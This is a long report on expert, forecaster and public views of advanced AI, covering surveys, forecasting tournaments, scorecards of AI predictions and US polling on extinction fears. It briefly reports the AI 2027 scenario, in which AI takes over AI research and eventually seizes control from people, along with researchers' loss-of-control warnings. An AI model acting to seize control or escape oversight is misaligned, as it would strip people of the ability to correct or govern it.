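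In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania argues that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus but that this field has none. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He is right that nobody should treat 10% as a measured fact. But the disagreement is not a reason to assume the risk is negligible, because averaging the opinions on both sides would still give a substantial number.

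Grace defends the survey without claiming that the forecasts are reliable. She argues that people used to say nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the answers prove them wrong. She adds that governments have to guess about the future whether they regulate AI or leave it alone. Her case for taking the worry seriously is strong, and it does not depend on whether the true figure is 2% or 20%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

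Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which avoids one weakness of the AI Impacts surveys by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute sends out new questions every month, many about events it can check within a few years.

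*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's results for April and May 2026, including a question that members had first answered in the summer of 2025. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose over the nine months from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of individual answers moved by no more than one point, and 11% fell by more than one point.

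The panel also forecast AGI. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

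The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives at all and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, which multiply to only a 40% chance by 2050. They also gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 if it happens before 2100, so their overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it still puts AGI well after 2042, even though HLMI includes physical work and should be harder to achieve. Part of the difference may come from the panel's membership, and part from the requirement that a product be on sale and that most members agree about it.

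Even careful forecasters can misdescribe such results. *Introducing LEAP* stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that could write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would also have answered 23%. After a reader complained, the institute corrected the wording in its report.

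In spring 2026, 57.5% of the panel's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, close to the 56% of AI experts who said the same in a 2025 Pew survey.

People who work at the leading companies expect much faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and found that 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Anthropic's staff see new systems before outsiders do, but they also chose to join a company whose founders expected rapid progress, and many would profit from it. Their answers suggest that the AI Impacts date might have been somewhat earlier if more company researchers had replied.

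### People who changed their minds

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known researchers to have changed their minds, both say that AI progressed faster than they had expected. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Bengio as saying that people in the field had expected AI in decades or centuries, but "it might be just in a few years". Hinton said in 2023 that he no longer thought machines would take 30 to 50 years or longer to become smarter than people. In September 2026 he called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

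That month Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He had worked on the problem for years, so the news was how soon he thought it might happen.

Such statements get more attention than the views of researchers who have not changed their minds and are a poor guide to how common a view is. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda at no less than 10%. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams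 are over-represented. Even so, Nanda's figure, which he called absurdly high, matches the median in the December 2024 survey.

People can also change their minds only about how fast AI will advance. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he said he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics.

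Ege Erdil of Mechanize still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel hosted later that month, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. That is a decade later than Patel's date for expert-level AI, but 58 years earlier than the date AI researchers gave in December 2024 for the automation of all occupations.

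## Whose forecasts of AI progress came true?

Since 2021, most people who forecast AI's test scores for specific dates have guessed too low. People who predicted that AI would soon drive everyone's cars or replace a whole profession have mostly overestimated how fast that would happen. Some groups have done clearly better than others, but a good record on test scores has so far been of little help in judging who is right about extinction.

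### Contests before ChatGPT

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on two hard benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). They expected the best system to score about 13% on MATH by June 2022, but it scored 50%.

In a follow-up for 2023, forecasters again underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues report that the superforecasters were the least accurate, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the most accurate. Machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead states that experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters did, so it is unclear which group did worse at the start.

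In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, compared those answers with the crowd's forecasts. AI had improved on benchmarks faster than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers had grown more slowly than expected. Prieto doubts that these other measures reveal much about AI. One of them covered the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

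### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more ambitious test from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats to humanity. The organisers wanted to know whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-range forecasters held particular views about the long run.

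The participants answered 59 questions, many of them for several dates, in four stages that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts.
4. Each merged group saw the forecasts and arguments of the others.

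Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so they also rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate guesses of what other participants would answer. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 short-range questions. The results for AI, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, show how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

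| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four outcomes. A single surprise would not show that they had forecast badly, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But the four errors look more like one large mistake about the speed of AI than four independent ones, because faster progress in general would raise every score. The experts seem to have made the same mistake, though less badly.

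On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. For 2024, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice as high as the superforecasters'. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in whatever technology they study, and AI happened to be the field where it occurred.

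Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not beat extending the trend.

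### No agreement on extinction

The tournament's organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the experts' 3% chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

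Four months of discussion barely changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing view when the outcome is too far off to embarrass them. Those most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

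Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes more ordinary explanations from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

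The experts were not a typical sample of their fields, either. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to preventing extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end.

The experts' better forecasts of AI's test scores do not show that they are right about extinction. The organisers compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their long-range risk estimates and found correlations that were all close to zero. One reason may be that the people most and least worried about AI had made similar short-range forecasts on many questions, so those forecasts could not be used to tell which group understood the danger better. Participants who were good at guessing other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, but predicting a group's opinion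 is a different skill from predicting the future, and the whole group might be wrong.

The superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI progress, which gives them some reason to raise their estimate of extinction risk from AI. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while the experts gave it 9%. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk from AI rose to 1%. That is still a third of the experts' original figure, so most of the disagreement must be about what happens after AGI arrives. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an additional $10,000 on reducing extinction risks.

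### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would be a year later. Half of the 421 respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
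| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

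The forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, but predicted too little progress on two and too much on one. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. This helped people who answered later, because they could see that progress had sped up.

The respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the $4.7 billion baseline was several months out of date. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion. But the respondents greatly overestimated public concern about AI.

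They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' potential to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Many had argued correctly that AI would struggle to invent a truly new threat, but they had not expected it to help people with only basic training as much as it did.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but neither group was significantly more accurate. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to settle when HLMI will arrive. The survey also shows how much a group's record can depend on the period, since people who expect rapid progress will look more accurate in a fast year, such as 2025, than in a slow one.

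### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd scored the previous 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, while heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He thought a person would have done well by assuming that anything these executives promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

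Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members. He predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming. By the end of 2025, AI had already passed his FrontierMath forecast and reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro. He thinks only his revenue forecast may have been too optimistic. His median for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, though he still expected the result to fall within his stated range.

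Other forecasts became outdated almost at once. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made in spring 2026 of the longest software task that AI would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of that year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Todd reports that AI had already reached three hours in April. Superforecasters expected slightly more than experts here, so they do not always forecast the slowest progress.

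Todd's scorecard slightly overstates how often forecasts were too slow, because he judged many of them before their deadline at the end of 2026. If AI passes a predicted score in September, the forecast is already too slow, but nobody can call a forecast too fast until the deadline has passed. This bias does not account for the FrontierMath result, where AI beat Todd's forecast by a year.

Forecasts based on trend lines have continued to do well. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander extended recent results to July 2026 and estimated that AI would match the best human forecasters about six months later. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. A single competition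 involves a good deal of luck, but if the trend line was wrong, it probably underestimated the pace of progress.

### Two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast, in August 2021. He reviewed it with Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

He had predicted that excitement about chatbots would grow through 2023, when companies would spend more than $100 million to train a single model and earn the money back. He expected developers to lose interest in making models bigger and to let them work for longer in "bureaucracies", his word for groups of models that check and build on each other's work, which developers now call agents. He also expected useful AI assistants in 2026, and no effect on economic growth by then. All of this was roughly right, though some of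 it was too cautious. He had imagined hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots, and over a billion now do.

He was wrong about politics, where he expected a flood of AI propaganda and a split of the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives. Neither happened on the scale he feared, although he is unsure how much hidden propaganda there is. He also expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did. He thought developers would create agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. He foresaw the dispute between the United States and China over chips, but expected it in 2024, two years later than it happened.

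Kokotajlo graded his own predictions, and he admits that some were too vague to score. He also thinks he was lucky to get so many of the years right. He deserves more credit for correctly describing the order of the main technical steps, because he published the essay before ChatGPT existed, when very few people expected anything like what he described.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a similar story about the following years. In it, AI takes over more and more of AI research and eventually becomes able to seize control from people. Collier told Kokotajlo that the story had felt like science fiction to many readers, and that parts of it had felt that way to her.

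Todd cites the project's own tracking, which found that AI had progressed 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. After 18 months, that would put the real world about two to five months behind. The scenario underestimated income, though. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The team behind the scenario also did well in the AI Digest survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its members came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did worst on software problems and machine-learning research, where they predicted faster progress than occurred.

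None of this confirms the most alarming part of *AI 2027*, which describes events that have not yet had time to happen. Kokotajlo himself says these later events may be harder to predict than those in his 2021 essay, because they depend on more technical breakthroughs in a row. The accurate opening is a reason to take the rest seriously as a forecast of capabilities, but it is little evidence for the claim about risk.

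### Mathematics

Forecasters made some of their largest mistakes about mathematics. The clearest example is from December 2024, when AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these problems in 2000, and by 2024 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

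Forecasts made later predicted earlier dates but were still cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. The same panel gave a 20% chance by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

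Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted what happened. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Other experts shared Marcus's doubts. That June, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute had said that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the Millennium Prize Problems. Sceptics on the expert panel pointed out that a talented teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known methods, while a mathematician can spend a whole career failing to solve a Millennium problem. It was reasonable to doubt that a system that could solve Olympiad problems would soon solve a Millennium problem. Todd had expected the same gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.

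In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, another Millennium problem, is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Computer proof checkers have verified a formal version of the proof.

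Schmidt's forecast was right, and the researchers' median date was about 28 years too late. But four Millennium problems were still wholly or partly open in late November, including P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

Even after such a clear result, the wording of a forecast still matters, because two people who agree about what AI will do could give dates years apart on differently worded questions. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. A journal can take years to check a long proof, so they may have expected some of the delay to come from publishing rather than mathematics. The expert panel's question also counted proofs in which AI gave substantial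 help.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Part of the surprise comes from how people score benchmarks. A score cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot rise at a constant percentage rate forever, unlike the length of the software tasks a system can complete. It usually follows an S-shaped curve. A weak system fails nearly all the problems, and even a large improvement adds only a few points. Once its ability reaches the level a typical problem requires, an improvement of the same size adds many more.

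Odds make this easier to see. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Suppose a system's odds triple every six months:

| Months | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 18 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 24 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 30 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 36 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 42 | 22 | 96% |

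The system improves at the same rate throughout, but its score rises by only 7 points in the first year and by 37 in the second. Someone who extended the first year's gain in a straight line would expect a score of 23% after three years instead of 88%. Towards the end, the score flattens again because few problems remain, so the system can look as if it has stopped improving.

Todd says he made this mistake in early 2025. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 34. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, which multiplied the odds by another 23 in nine months. Measured by odds, progress was rapid throughout, with no single leap.

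Some jumps are real, however. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%. The odds of a correct answer rose about 60-fold in seven months after hardly changing for four years, so the shape of the curve cannot fully explain the jump. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, and this made a large difference.

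Knowing about the S-curve can also make a forecaster too confident. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected SWE-bench Verified scores to approach 90% because benchmarks tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. A low score also does not mean a jump is coming, since a benchmark can stay near zero for years.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

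In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, but there were none. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, so the sceptics who thought this impossible were wrong too. Kokotajlo recalls that in 2021 he predicted no self-driving cars by 2026. But driverless cars have spread slowly, and AIgazine reports that the expert panel expected them to make only a fifth of ride-hailing trips by 2030.

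Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake about medicine. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and hire them. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and a hospital that wants to replace one has to consider who is responsible for a missed tumour. The error is a good reason not to accept Hinton's dates on reputation alone, though it doesn't show that his later warnings about AI are wrong.

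AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Hinton's prediction as a miss, along with three more recent ones:

- Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. At that point the best systems could reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad but still failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld. In 2020 he had already said that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years.
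- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he seems to have been right about the direction but too early, and too sweeping if he meant the whole industry.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change how much companies produced. Companies did begin to use agents, but the effect on their output was small.

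AI has still had no large effect on total employment or economic output. Todd and most of the other forecasters he scored correctly expected none by this point, unlike the most excited executives.

In most of these failures, forecasters saw what a system could do, or would soon be able to do, and assumed that the world would quickly reorganise around it. A benchmark score depends only on the system, but replacing drivers or radiologists also depends on regulators, customers, insurers and rare situations in which a mistake could kill someone. Revenue is an exception, because companies have paid for AI faster than almost anyone expected, though this spending has not yet shown up as a large change in the economy.

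### Choosing only the hits

Two scorecards of AI forecasts reached different conclusions, mainly because they collected different forecasts. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its twelve forecasts and counted only one as a hit, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Two months later, Todd concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. AI Forecast Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions", and people usually get attention by predicting something dramatic. Todd relied largely on questions that a panel had answered in advance, and about half of those in his article concern test scores or revenue, where AI did best.

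Forecasts can also come true by luck. If 500 people each picked a year for AGI at random from the fifty years 2025 to 2074, about ten would be exactly right. Kokotajlo names Shane Legg among those who were most right, because Legg expected AGI in the late 2020s and founded DeepMind on that basis. Legg may well prove to be right, but his forecast has not come true yet. Kokotajlo also acknowledges that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic, including Amodei, had expected AGI by now.

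The best protection is a complete record that the forecaster publishes in advance and never edits. The annual State of AI Report (2026) comes close. It has made about ten predictions a year since 2018 and graded all 69 that have come due. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The report grades its own predictions, but it publishes the reason for each verdict so that readers can object. A rate near 50% is better than it sounds, because most of the predictions were for specific and unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover.

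An analysis of the authors' forecasts from 2018 to 2024 found that they were most accurate on products and the behaviour of AI companies, at 75%, and least accurate on geopolitics and investment, at 38%. Many of the forecasts that missed were right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

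## What does the public believe about the risk from advanced AI?

In the autumn of 2026, about a third of Americans expressed strong fear that AI could end humanity, and well over half expressed at least some fear. Yet very few name AI among their most important issues. General unease about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed overall since, although young people and liberals have become more worried.

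### Before 2022

Pollsters rarely asked the public about advanced AI before ChatGPT, and most who did asked only once. Our World in Data, which compiles long-run statistics, notes that comparable surveys over many years are rare.

In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person by 2028. The median answer was 54%. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had not expected this until 2061, though their survey defined it more strictly. The public may have expected faster progress than researchers did, but people also tend to answer close to 50% when they have no idea.

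For six years, the polling company YouGov had regularly asked people in Britain which threats to human survival they considered greatest. YouGov (2023) then reported that the share who named AI had suddenly risen by 10 points. Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, asked Americans in 2020 and again from 2024 to choose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about its risks. Research!America (2026) found that over time more people in every age group chose the risks. By 2026, 60% of those aged 18 to 24 did so, though 57% of those aged 25 to 34 still chose the benefits.

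### Unease since 2021

Pew Research Center has the clearest yearly record. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It varies the order of the first two answers to avoid favoring either (Pew Research Center, 2026). In June 2026, 3,488 people answered, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026).

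| Year | All adults | Under 30 | 65 and over | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 43 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 45 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 61 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 59 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 56 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 59 | 49 | 56 |

Nearly all of the national rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Since 2023, large rises in concern among some groups have offset large falls among others. Concern has fallen by 10 points among Republicans and risen by 10 among Democrats. It rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. Over the same period, concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

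Bentley University and Gallup ask whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% of respondents said it did more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Opinion on this question improved and then worsened, while Pew's figure barely moved. The two results are compatible because someone can think AI does as much good as harm and still feel uneasy about it. Young adults' views again changed a great deal, with the share of under-30s who saw more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

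The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same people twice, which makes it easier to tell a real change of opinion from a chance difference between samples. Of the 1,330 adults who answered in February and March 2026, 1,241 answered again in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%. The center estimates that the true change was between a fall of 7.2 points and a rise of 2.4, so there may have been no change. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, far too much to be chance, so people can evidently turn against data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI as a whole.

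Other polls in 2026 found that most Americans took a negative view of AI. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, as reported by Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. In October, 57% told ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos that AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These figures are much higher than Gallup's 39%, and the main reason is probably the choice of answers:

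| Poll in 2026 | Subject | Negative | Equal or mixed | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Harm or good overall | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew, February | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Effect on the country over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | – | – |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | – | 42% |

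In all three polls that offered a middle answer, about 40% of Americans were negative about AI's effect on society, but a majority were negative when they had no middle answer to choose. Polls can therefore support either the claim that most Americans think AI is bad for society or the claim that most do not, depending on the answers offered.

### Fear that AI will end humanity

Unlike the questions above, YouGov's polls have asked directly about extinction since 2023, using the words "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov recruits people through an opt-in panel, then selects and weights them to resemble the population. The figures below come from YouGov (2023), a later YouGov poll that year, MarketingProfs, and YouGov (2025).

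| Date | American adults | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

Fear of extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, even though AI improved considerably. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is less certain. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, and if the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference would be √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The rise is therefore only just larger than chance would explain.

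By September 2026, liberals were more likely than conservatives to worry that AI would end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives figures of 61% and 44%. Pew's figures also show concern rising among liberals, but they show it falling among conservatives.

Fear that AI will end humanity is distinct from general unease about it, and in 2023 the difference was clearest by age. In a YouGov poll that April, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those 65 and older. On Pew's question about AI in daily life, the older group was more concerned, by 61% to 42%. Frequent users show a similar contrast. In the YouGov poll, 63% of them feared that AI would end humanity, against 37% of those who never used it. But in Annenberg's 2026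 survey, only 29% of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, against 54% of non-users. Perhaps people who use AI often are more impressed by its power, and so find both its benefits and its dangers easier to believe in. Pollsters have not tested this, and the two surveys were three years apart.

### Does the question create the fear?

Critics suspected that YouGov's earlier questions had frightened people. In the large April 2023 poll, respondents had read about AI overtaking human intelligence, and about technology leaders who feared "profound risks to society and humanity", before they were asked about extinction. A few days later YouGov polled another 1,000 people, leaving out the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moving the one about the leaders' fears to the end. It also listed eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that extinction by AI was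 impossible, which 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned about extinction by AI, so the order of the questions had not produced the fear.

But the longer list suggests that people easily say they are "somewhat concerned". AI came fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of respondents were concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine threats. Some of these people may have answered carelessly, a known problem with opt-in samples.

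Naming a threat also makes it more worrying. Before showing respondents the list, YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were concerned. More were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, which makes little sense because "any cause" includes nuclear weapons. AI researchers made a similar mistake when they gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI in general.

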